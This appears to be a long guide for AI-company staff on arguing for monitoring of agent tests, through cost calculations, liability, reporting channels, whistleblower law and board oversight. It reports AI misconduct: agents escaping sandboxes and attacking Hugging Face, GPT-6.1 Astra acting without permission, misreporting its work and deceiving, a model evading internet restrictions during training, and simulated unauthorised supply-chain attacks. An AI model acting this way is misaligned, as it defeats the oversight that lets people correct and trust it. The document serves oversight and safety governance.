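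The pattern is consistent with managers buying silence, but it doesn't show that they meant to, or that the options kept anyone quiet. Sloan (2016), in a discussion of that paper, calls the evidence "largely circumstantial". The companies with whistleblowers may have differed in other ways, and many employees probably didn't know the accounts were wrong. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* cites a later study in which unrestricted ordinary shares also reduced whistleblowing, so the 2016 result has some support from other research.

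False accounts raise the share price directly, and reporting them lowers it again. Testing an AI model without monitoring doesn't inflate the price in the same way, but it helps keep a release on schedule. Anthropic's listing alone was expected to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. A late release would immediately affect a colleague who hopes to sell shares next spring, whereas the model might never escape, or might escape after the colleague had sold.

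Colleagues who own shares may be sincere when they say that the sandbox is safe enough, but their shares may make that view easier to believe. If the engineer owns shares too, mentioning this could help, because someone who would lose money from a delay has no obvious selfish reason to ask for one.

### The ten-day delay in figures

Suppose the executive in the example asks what the company would gain from the delay. The finance team works out that starting the tests ten working days late would also delay the release and lose the company $40 million. The engineer estimates that the tests have a 3 per cent chance of causing a serious escape without the monitors and a 1 per cent chance with them. All these figures are invented.

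The expected saving is the reduction in the chance of an escape multiplied by the loss an escape would cause. If an escape would cost the company $1.5 billion in lawsuits, investigations and lost work, the expected saving from the monitors is 2 per cent of that, or $30 million. This is $10 million less than the delay costs, so the executive should refuse if only the company's interests count.

An escape would also hurt people outside the company, who might lose another $3 billion if the agents damaged hospitals and businesses that could never recover their losses. The total loss would then be $4.5 billion, and the expected saving from the delay would be $90 million, more than twice its cost. The delay is therefore worthwhile for society as a whole, but not for the company that has to pay for it.

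Now suppose a new law makes the company compensate outsiders for $1 billion of their losses. The escape is no more likely or damaging, but the company's share of the losses rises to $2.5 billion. Its expected saving from the delay becomes $50 million, and an executive who cares only about the company should approve the delay.

The research lead might think the monitors would cut the chance of an escape by only half a percentage point. The company's expected saving would then fall to $12.5 million, even with the new law, and the delay would again cost more than it saves.

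| Whose losses count | Loss from an escape | Reduction in risk | Expected saving | Worth $40 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | $1.5 billion | 2 points | $30 million | No |
| Everyone's | $4.5 billion | 2 points | $90 million | Yes |
| The company's, under the new law | $2.5 billion | 2 points | $50 million | Yes |
| The company's, under the new law | $2.5 billion | 0.5 points | $12.5 million | No |

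If the delay reduces the risk by half a percentage point, it isn't worth it for society either, because the expected saving on the full $4.5 billion is only $22.5 million. An engineer who argued from everyone's losses instead of the company's would therefore still lose the argument. The engineer could still object that strangers never agreed to the risk, but that objection doesn't depend on these figures.

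### Arguing about the chance of an escape

The engineer would gain much more from finding out whether the monitors cut the risk by two points or half a point than from spending a day improving the memo's wording. Experiments have produced conflicting results about which kind of argument persuades managers, but a $12.5 million benefit would not justify a $40 million cost however the memo was worded.

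Little evidence supports either estimate. OpenAI's 80 losses of control can't be converted into a rate without the number of tests. The rate would be 2 per cent if they happened in 4,000 test runs, but 0.1 per cent if they happened in 80,000. Many of the incidents may also have been much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, and another company's sandbox may be better or worse than OpenAI's.

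The engineer can work out how large the reduction has to be for the delay to pay for itself by dividing the cost of the delay by the loss. For the company alone, this is $40 million divided by $1.5 billion, or about 2.7 percentage points. It is 1.6 points under the new law and about 0.9 for society. The executive then only has to decide whether the reduction is above or below one of these figures, which is easier than agreeing on an exact number.

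The engineer, the research lead and the member of the safety team could each write down an estimate before discussing it, so that the most senior person's guess doesn't influence the others. If their estimates differ widely, they should look for the reason. Perhaps the research lead assumes that the sandbox blocks all outside traffic and the engineer doubts it. Two security specialists could spend a day trying to get out of the sandbox, which would cost far less than $40 million and might change someone's mind.

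The delay may cost the company less than $40 million in revenue, because some customers will buy the model two weeks later instead of going elsewhere. If the tests can start late and still finish before the release, as the engineer hoped, most of the cost disappears. A three-day delay might cost $12 million, and the monitors would then have to cut the risk by only 0.8 points for the delay to pay for itself. But if three days is enough to connect only half the monitors, the reduction in risk will be smaller too.

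Both sides have reasons to skew their figures. An engineer who raises the estimate from two points to three because the original result didn't support the case may win this argument, but the research lead will be less likely to trust the next estimate. It is more honest to show the executive the calculation that falls short and explain which losses it leaves out.

### What liability changes

In the example, the new law made the delay worthwhile for the company, although the agents had not changed. An employee who lost an argument last year may therefore win it this year because a legislature or court has since acted.

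This may already be happening. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they direct in cybersecurity tests hack someone, a situation much like the engineer's. Companies may also act before they are held liable. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reported in May that some companies with chatbots had begun changing their policies to prepare for possible investigations.

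The engineer is probably not a lawyer and shouldn't guess what a court would award. It is better to ask the legal team how much of the outsiders' loss the company might have to cover, and put the answer in the memo with the lawyer's name. This also brings in someone whose job is to worry about the company's liability and who has no stake in the test schedule.

A company can be held liable only when somebody can trace the harm to it. A break-in at a known business leaves logs, and the victim has lawyers. If an agent left a flaw in software that thousands of small firms use, each firm might lose a little and never learn why. The company would then have no financial reason to prevent the harm, even if the law made it liable.

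### Harms too large for a company to pay

The company-interest argument can be useful even to an employee who fears a catastrophe. A company can't lose more than it is worth, but the largest AI companies are worth a great deal. Anthropic's market value was about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. If a safeguard removed a one-in-10,000 chance of an accident that would destroy a company of that size, it would save the owners an expected $130 million, more than three times the cost of the ten-day delay.

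The company's calculation does leave out any damage above that limit. If the accident did $20 trillion of damage, the same safeguard would save society $2 billion, but the calculation would include only a small part of that. At one chance in a million, the safeguard would save society $20 million but be worth only $1.3 million to the owners. Insurance can't easily close the gap. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

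The argument fails for dangers that would kill everyone. Thezvi notes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if everyone died, so an investor choosing between them can ignore that outcome. An executive can therefore learn very little from the share price about how likely extinction is. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* jokingly made a similar point with a mock risk factor in which a company couldn't guarantee that its products wouldn't cause the collapse of civilisation.

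Even when the calculation favours caution, an executive may find it hard to act on a one in 10,000 chance that nobody can measure. An employee who is mainly worried about a catastrophe will usually also need a moral argument or an appeal to the company's mission. The company-interest argument can still help, because the monitors that might catch a catastrophic escape would also catch the ordinary escapes that lead to lawsuits.

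### "Our rivals will go ahead anyway"

An executive who accepts the engineer's figures may still reply that a delay is pointless because other companies won't wait. People inside AI companies take this reasoning seriously. Coxon said Anthropic's staff were "locked in a race" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, wrote that AI companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors. Wang and Soni report that some analysts and experts doubt any leading company would slow down if that gave its rivals an advantage.

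The executive may mean that customers will go to a rival during the delay. The $40 million should include that cost. If the finance team has already included it, the executive can't count it again as a separate objection.

Or the executive may mean that the danger will exist whatever the company does. This is sometimes true of a release. If a rival already sells a model that is just as good at hacking, withholding a similar model may protect very few people. But it is mostly false of the engineer's tests. Suppose a rival's tests also have a 3 per cent chance of causing a serious escape. The chance that at least one of the two companies has an escape is then about 5.9 per cent. If the engineer's company connects its monitors, that chance falls to about 4 per cent, so the monitors reduce the risk almost as much as they would if the rival ran no tests.

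An accident at one company can also hurt the others. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would harm its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This shared risk is a better reason to want rules that apply to every company than to neglect safety, though an executive could decide not to bother with safety because a rival's mistake might hurt the company however careful it was.

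Rivals do sometimes agree, at least in public. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies improve their most advanced models more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* (2026), and Altman promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Weeks later, executives from six technology companies signed a voluntary safety pledge after meeting President Trump. But Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay, and according to thezvi's reading of its filing, the company won't slow down on its own.

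The engineer can't negotiate with other companies, but the executive may be able to. The engineer could suggest that the company propose an industry rule requiring monitoring for all agent tests, so that it isn't the only one to lose ten days. Companies would take months to agree on such a rule, so the engineer would still need an answer about Monday's tests.

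## Using reporting channels and release reviews

By now, the research lead and the executive who sets the release date may both have turned down the engineer in the invented example. The engineer can still try two formal procedures. Anyone at the company can report a concern through an *internal channel*, such as a hotline or a compliance office. A *release review* is a required check that a model meets safety standards before the company releases it or uses it more widely.

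A report to a hotline doesn't stop planned tests unless someone acts on it. In a release review, the company holds the model back until someone with authority judges it safe enough. But a review covers only the decisions the company requires it for, which are mainly releases.

### What happens to a report at OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) treats misconduct and AI safety concerns separately in its reporting policy. Misconduct mostly means breaking a law or a company rule. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The policy's examples include gaps in testing and weak monitoring. The engineer's worry would count as an AI safety concern at OpenAI.

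OpenAI staff can report misconduct to a manager, to the compliance, legal or human resources teams, or to the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and checks that the investigator has no conflict of interest. The investigator gathers documents, interviews people, determines whether anyone broke a rule and agrees on the outcome with the appropriate manager. The person who made the report should normally get an update within 30 days.

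OpenAI prefers staff to raise AI safety concerns in ordinary meetings, because settling them takes a lot of background knowledge. Staff who are uncomfortable doing so, or who think an issue needs more attention, can go to the compliance team or the Integrity Line at any time. The compliance team consults experts on the subject. It may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the concern, or escalate it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI stresses that this process is not a formal investigation, and it sets deadlines only for misconduct reports.

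The compliance team therefore checks whether the right people are deciding if a test is dangerous, and whether they have enough information. It doesn't make that decision itself. This limit is sensible because compliance officers aren't equipped to settle technical arguments about sandboxes, but it means that OpenAI can handle a report properly without changing anything. If the research lead had the authority to approve the tests and has read the logs, the team could close the case even though the engineer still thinks an agent might escape.

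The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who speak up at AI companies, criticised OpenAI's earlier three-page policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) says OpenAI has since fully or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. It also says that an employee who disagrees with the result has no stated right of appeal and no direct route to the board's committee. It adds that OpenAI doesn't explain how independent the compliance team is of the lawyers and executives, and that the company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable beyond what the law already requires.

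### How other companies compare

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not made public. Staff can report anonymously through software from NAVEX. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they are about that officer.

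The officer knows the policy better than a compliance lawyer would, but also decides with the chief executive whether a risk assessment is good enough. An employee who thinks Anthropic approved a release on a weak assessment would be reporting the decision to one of the two people who made it. To report to the president instead, the employee might have to present a technical objection as an accusation against a named executive.

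Anthropic staff can also raise concerns that do not involve a breach of the company's scaling policy. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. Anthropic describes only the channel for reporting breaches of the scaling policy as anonymous, so an employee who wants to criticise an unmonitored test anonymously may have to argue that the test breaks the policy.

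Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own, but that Google's general code of conduct sets out where to take concerns and forbids retaliation against employees and the extended workforce. An evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands ranked Google's system among the bottom three, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*.

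The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, also asked them in 2025 what their policies contained. Four companies gave these answers:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers safety concerns that break no specific policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Covers misleading outsiders about AI capabilities | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, but no technical protection specified |
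| Can investigate senior managers without approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sets out penalties for retaliation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sets out how to investigate retaliation | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The companies supplied these answers themselves, and outsiders mostly couldn't read the policies they described. Anthropic said its policy covered safety concerns even when no specific rule had been broken. The policy it later published doesn't cover such concerns, though its unpublished policies may. All four companies also said their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior managers independently, but this helps little with a safety concern if the company doesn't formally investigate such concerns, as at OpenAI.

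AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* reviewed public information on reporting channels at seven companies and found wide differences in scope, protection against retaliation and independence of review. AIWI has also argued that companies with unpublished policies are unlikely to have better ones than OpenAI's. This inference is weak because a company can keep a good policy private, and OpenAI published its first policy only after a scandal over its exit agreements.

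### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, made some of these promises legal requirements. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the law protects certain AI whistleblowers and requires certain companies to set up anonymous reporting channels.

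The act protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also occur in one of a few listed ways, such as through help with biological weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

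The employee can report the problem to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix it. The company may not punish the employee for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. The act's special protection does not cover telling a journalist.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide the anonymous channel and tell employees about their rights. They have to update the person who made a report every month. At least once a quarter, they must share reports and responses with officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses. AIWI found that OpenAI's January policy didn't explicitly commit to the monthly updates, the quarterly reports or the yearly notice, though OpenAI may do all three in practice. OpenAI lets all its staff use the anonymous line, which is more than the act requires.

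The engineer may not qualify for the act's protection. Someone on the safety team almost certainly assesses the risk of incidents, but someone who maintains test software might not. The engineer would also need reasonable cause to believe that an escape could do damage on that scale, but so far has only a gap in monitoring and some old files. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* criticised an earlier draft of the act for setting such a high threshold. That draft required more than 100 casualties, so an employee would probably not have been protected for revealing that a model could help terrorists with conventional explosives.

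An older state law, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, protects any employee in the state who reports a breach of the law, whether to the government or inside the company. The institute mainly objected that this law does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. SB 53 may also have made the older law more useful. It requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an employee who reports a breach of a framework is probably also reporting a breach of the law.

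### Protection elsewhere

According to the Institute for Law & AI, a general Illinois statute protects any employee who believes in good faith that an employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. Section 740 of New York's labour law applies a similar test and covers reports to a supervisor. Neither law requires the employee to work on safety or to foresee a billion dollars of damage. But most people who work on frontier models are in California, so these broader laws protect few of them.

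The United States has no general federal law that protects private-sector whistleblowers. In 2025, senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover reports of substantial and specific dangers from AI even when no one has broken a law. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the bill would protect reports made to officials or within the company, but not disclosures to the media, and that it probably would not cover fears of highly speculative harms. Congress had not passed the bill by January 2026, according to AIWI.

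The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial law that bans retaliation, does not protect employees who report only inside their company. To be protected, they would also have to report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets and may not be interested in a missing monitor.

The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the EU's AI Act adds specific protection for people who work with AI companies, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* explains. The EU appendix to OpenAI's policy extends protection to job applicants, former employees, suppliers and shareholders, among others. It also promises that only authorised staff will learn who made a report, unless that person consents or the law requires disclosure. Going to the press may be protected in limited circumstances,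 such as when the danger is imminent or an earlier report did not lead to appropriate action in time.

Anthropic openly supported SB 53, but The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these laws could expose trade secrets.

### When a channel exists only on paper

For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies and found that about a fifth had obstacles to reporting. An employee can do a similar test of their own company's hotline by sending it a harmless question and seeing who answers and how soon.

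AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies and found that many didn't know about their company's reporting system or didn't understand it. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap. One person expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than being fired, and another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. At least one former insider believed that managers automatically heard about anyone who took whistleblowing training.

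These interviews show what some people fear, but not how common the fear is or whether it is justified. People who already distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to a whistleblower organisation. AIWI and Coventry University have designed a larger anonymous survey for staff at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AIWI was still collecting answers in mid-2026 and planned to publish a report.

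The companies could answer part of the question by publishing how many reports they receive and what happens to them. According to AIWI, none of the main AI companies does so regularly, although Anthropic has given some informal figures and has promised internal and external reviews of how staff follow its policy. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a company receives few reports because it has few problems or because its staff are afraid to report them.

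The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure better suited to disputes about judgement. Since 1980, employees who disagree with one of its technical decisions have been able to file a *differing professional opinion* without accusing anyone of misconduct. Under the agency's Management Directive 10.159, a panel of people who took no part in the decision reviews the objection, and the employee can propose candidates for one of the seats. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal to a higher official.

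The agency can still reject the objection. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former senior inspector for the agency at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until the agency knew it could withstand newly discovered earthquake risks. The agency rejected his objection, then rejected his appeal in 2014, and the plant kept running. Peck got a written answer from people who understood the subject, which OpenAI's policy doesn't guarantee, but the process took more than a year. The invented company would need a much faster process for a test that starts next week.

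### How OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped the release of a model planned for the following month because of results from its own tests. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, that the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical", the top level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

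OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It then tested whether the model would attack the systems around a test instead of solving the task, as the agents had at Hugging Face. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of trials when OpenAI switched its safeguards off, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was low enough and released GPT-6 Astra.

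GPT-6.1 Astra wrote better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, handled complex jobs on its own and was less likely to give up when a task became hard, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. OpenAI intended to build the new model into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool.

The tests also found faults in the model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. NDTV Profit adds that it was deceptive more often than its predecessor.

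Some of the faults may have had the same cause as the improvements. Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, described a trade-off between a model that respects its limits and one that keeps working when a task gets hard. Persistence makes an agent useful, but it can also lead the agent to act without permission when there is no other way to finish the task.

On September 28, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Jain told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Otago Daily Times. OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model for later versions.

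Some news outlets called this a delay and others a cancellation. Both words are fair, because OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra but did release GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI advertises the newer model as better than GPT-6 Astra at professional work and a fifth cheaper per token, the unit of text OpenAI charges by.

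### What the review added

The researchers who found these faults had an advantage over the hypothetical engineer. The model had to pass review before release, so they only needed to show that it fell short of a standard OpenAI already claimed to apply, whereas the engineer has to justify delaying a test everyone expects to go ahead.

The review also produced evidence that one employee would have struggled to collect alone. OpenAI paid for the tests, gave researchers time to run them and could compare the results with those of the previous model. Without these tests, an employee who noticed GPT-6.1 Astra misreporting its work could have sent the compliance team a few examples, and a manager could have replied that every model does this sometimes. The concern is harder to dismiss that way when figures show that the new model misreports its work more often than the old one.

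When a team reports test results as part of its job, no member has to object individually, which may also spare them some of the resentment colleagues feel towards people who refuse on principle. Jain explained the decision publicly. It is unclear from the accounts who made the final decision, and under OpenAI's framework the chief executive could have released the model anyway.

A company decides how strict its release reviews are, and it can change the standard. Fortune (2025) reported that before OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it had promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Some safety experts praised the new version for its clearer categories, while others were worried. Seventeen months later, OpenAI approved the release of a model it rated Critical because it judged the safeguards strong enough. That judgement may have been right, but an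 employee who relies on a release standard to argue for caution may find that the company has dropped it a year later.

Reviewers can also miss problems. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best did what people wanted. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found it more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. The two results can both be correct because the tests differed. An employee who knows about the institute's test has a good reason to ask for it in the next review.

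The review also did little about models still in development. On September 20, while GPT-6.1 Astra was awaiting release, a different OpenAI model got around its internet restrictions during training and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours, well past OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a serious breach. No release review would have caught this, because nobody was proposing to release the model. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe too, but described the "extremely high bar" as the standard for models that reach users.

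### What else pushed OpenAI to stop

OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious that week. It had disclosed the chatbot incident on September 25 and suspended training, testing and tool use for its most powerful models. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida was already suing. The Australian government and the United Nations had found that OpenAI's agents had gained unauthorised access to their websites. Sam Altman had just joined other executives in calling for slower development, so releasing a model with known faults would have been embarrassing.

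OpenAI also had to think about its remaining safety staff. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August, during the delay of GPT-6 Astra, that OpenAI's head of ethics, its previous head of safety systems and two other senior people who had worked on safety or alignment had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. Freedman is an outsider and was discussing an earlier decision, but the same worry could have influenced the decision in September.

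These pressures explain why OpenAI might have wanted to look careful, but not why it cancelled Astra in particular. OpenAI released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol at the same time, while facing the same senators and lawsuits. It most likely treated the two models differently because their test results differed. However, Sol was probably less dangerous to begin with, and it gave OpenAI something to launch at its conference, which made Astra easier to cancel.

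So the review probably identified which model to stop, and the events of that summer probably made it easier to stop a model. A similar cancellation would test the review better if it happened when no agent had recently escaped and no rival was waiting for an excuse to criticise OpenAI.

### Using both procedures in the invented example

Some lawyers would advise the engineer not to use the internal channel. AIWI cites the National Whistleblower Center, which warns insiders that a company's lawyers must act in the company's interest, and notes that most people who suffer retaliation had reported internally first. This advice makes most sense for someone who has evidence of a crime and can take it to a regulator. The engineer wants to change a test that starts in a few days, and no government agency is likely to do that in time. AIWI recommends speaking to an independent lawyer before escalating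 anything serious. It also runs Third Opinion, a service where insiders can anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information.

The engineer should file the report as soon as the research lead refuses, and keep talking to the lead and the executive in the meantime. A company that acknowledges reports within two business days may still take weeks to answer them. Marking the report "tests start Monday" and naming the person who can postpone the tests gives the compliance team a chance to act in time.

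If the compliance team's job is to check who decided and what they knew, the engineer's report should cover both. The engineer could write: "The research lead approved these tests before anyone noticed that the monitors don't cover them. The two attached logs show files passing between agents. Nobody outside the team has reviewed the decision, and I think the head of safety should." This is easier to act on than a general warning about escaping agents, because the compliance team can check each statement without judging how likely an escape is.

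Anonymity would probably not help much, because the research lead already knows who has been asking about the gap. An anonymous report would also lose the backing of the safety team member who checked the logs. If the employee and the safety team member both sign, the company has two people to question. SB 53 probably protects at least one of them if the company is in California and the danger is serious enough.

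The release review is seven weeks away, too late to prevent an escape during the tests. But the reviewers will rely on the test results, so the engineer can ask them now whether they would accept results from unmonitored agents that could read each other's files. If they say no, starting the tests on Monday would save the research lead no time, because the team would have to rerun them before the release.

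## Taking a concern to the board

Suppose the compliance team closes the engineer's report because the research lead had the authority to approve the tests. Inside the company, only the board of directors can still overrule the executives. The board appoints the chief executive and oversees how the executives run the company. Most directors have other jobs, and a board may meet only once a quarter.

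Taking a concern to the board is a poor way to stop a test that starts in a few days. It is better suited to a problem that will still exist in three months, such as executives who keep approving unmonitored tests or who don't tell the directors about them.

### What directors can do, and what gets in the way

An executive can overrule the research lead, but only the board can overrule or replace the chief executive. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) write in *How to design an AI ethics board* that directors set the company's priorities and are responsible for overseeing its risks. Directors can also demand documents, hire outside investigators and tie the chief executive's pay to safety.

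Directors often lack the facts they need to use these powers. Many work part-time and rely on what management tells them, as Schuett and colleagues point out. If the executives who approved the tests also prepare the board's papers, the directors may never hear about the missing monitors. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the company releasing ChatGPT without telling the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Elon Musk's companies and has four children with Musk, who was suing OpenAI.

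Directors also have few chances to find things out for themselves, and one who comes to the office only for board meetings wouldn't know which engineer to ask about a sandbox. Ilya Sutskever, who was both OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, testified under oath in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he recalls seeing fellow director Tasha McCauley at the office about as often as there were board meetings.

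Some directors also have reasons not to examine a concern closely. They may own shares, owe their seat to the chief executive or be friends with the people they oversee. An employee can check directors' share ownership and past jobs, at least at a listed company, but friendships are harder to discover.

### Ways to reach a director

A board's safety committee is a good place to start because its members have already taken on the subject, but employees may have no direct way to contact it. OpenAI says its employees can go through the compliance team, which can pass a concern on to the committee. SB 53 now also requires large developers in California to send reports from their anonymous channels to officers and directors at least quarterly. That is too slow for an urgent concern but useful for a lasting problem.

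Schuett and colleagues suggest that a separate ethics board could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers and take their cases to the directors. In their example, which is close to the engineer's, an engineer finds a severe flaw, but the research lead wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Schuett and colleagues think this role is promising but warn that it could easily make things worse. It works only if employees know about the ethics board and trust it, and if one of its members has experience with such cases. An ethics board also usually can't force the directors to do anything. When the weapons maker Axon announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, nine of the board's eleven members resigned.

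The company's lawyers talk to the board regularly and know how to get an item onto its agenda. But they work for the company and may tell the executives everything an employee says to them.

Writing to a single director is faster. Directors decide as a group, though, so one director can ask questions but usually can't order anything. The director may also forward the message to the chief executive with the engineer's name on it. Before sending details, the engineer should ask whether the director would do this. The engineer should also keep technical documents on the company's own systems instead of e-mailing them to a director's private address.

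A written report can go through any of these people. The engineer can also ask the corporate secretary, who assembles the board's papers, to include it in those for the next meeting. This takes longer than e-mailing a friendly director, but every director receives the same text and the company keeps a copy.

### The Delaware duty of oversight

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, as are most large American companies, so Delaware's courts decide what directors owe these companies. Under Delaware's rules, an employee can appeal to the company's interests without estimating the cost of an AI's escape.

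The rules on board oversight go back to a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after investigations into payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for informing them about its compliance with the law. Under later rulings, directors can breach this duty in two ways, by failing to set up any reporting system or by setting one up and then knowingly ignoring the information it provides. Shareholders can sue over either breach on the company's behalf, and any money they win goes to the company.

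For years such suits almost always failed, until the case of Blue Bell, a large ice-cream maker whose products caused an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterial infection, in 2015. *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019) reports that three people died. Blue Bell recalled everything it had made, shut all its plants and laid off over a third of its staff, according to the Supreme Court of Delaware's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019).

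Blue Bell's directors argued that the company had followed food-safety regulations. The court answered that following regulations didn't show that the board itself had any system for monitoring food safety, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains. The shareholder's complaint supported an inference that the board had none, so the suit could go ahead. The court also doubted one director's independence, partly because the family that ran Blue Bell had led the fundraising that got a college building named after him.

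In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders proceed with a similar suit against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that managers had seen warning signs that never reached the directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing* (2021), it was one of several recent cases in which the court found that independent directors might be personally liable for failing to oversee a core risk.

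In 2023, a judge issued two rulings about sexual harassment complaints at McDonald's. In the first, he held that senior officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, though usually only for their own area, and must pass serious warnings upward. In the second, he dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the warnings by changing policies and training. The research lead in the invented example is probably too junior to be an officer, but the head of research may well be one.

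A shareholder could argue that containing agents is as central to an AI company as keeping factories clean is to an ice-cream maker like Blue Bell. On that argument, a board that receives no regular reports on agent tests would closely resemble Blue Bell's.

### How far the duty goes

These suits are still very hard to win. The *Caremark* judge called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment, because a shareholder has to show that directors acted in bad faith and were not just careless. The Blue Bell and Boeing rulings only allowed the suits to continue, and the law firm Jones Day saw no "sea change" in the Blue Bell decision. The directors then settled, for $60 million at Blue Bell and $237.5 million at Boeing, and insurers agreed to pay Boeing's settlement. A director who knows this is unlikely to worry much about losing personal assets.

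Delaware judges have also been reluctant to apply the duty to ordinary business risks. In 2009 one dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored warnings about the housing market, reasoning that taking risks is part of running a bank. If no law forbids unmonitored tests, directors could argue that these are ordinary business risks too. This defence is weaker in California if a test breaches the company's published safety framework, because the breach may also violate state law.

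More importantly for the engineer, the duty requires directors to inform themselves and respond in good faith, but doesn't tell them what to decide. A board can read the logs, discuss them for an hour and still let the tests run, in which case the engineer would have been heard but the danger would be just as large. So the duty gives directors a good reason to ask for a report on agent tests, but a weak reason to delay a particular test.

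### Why the warning should be in writing

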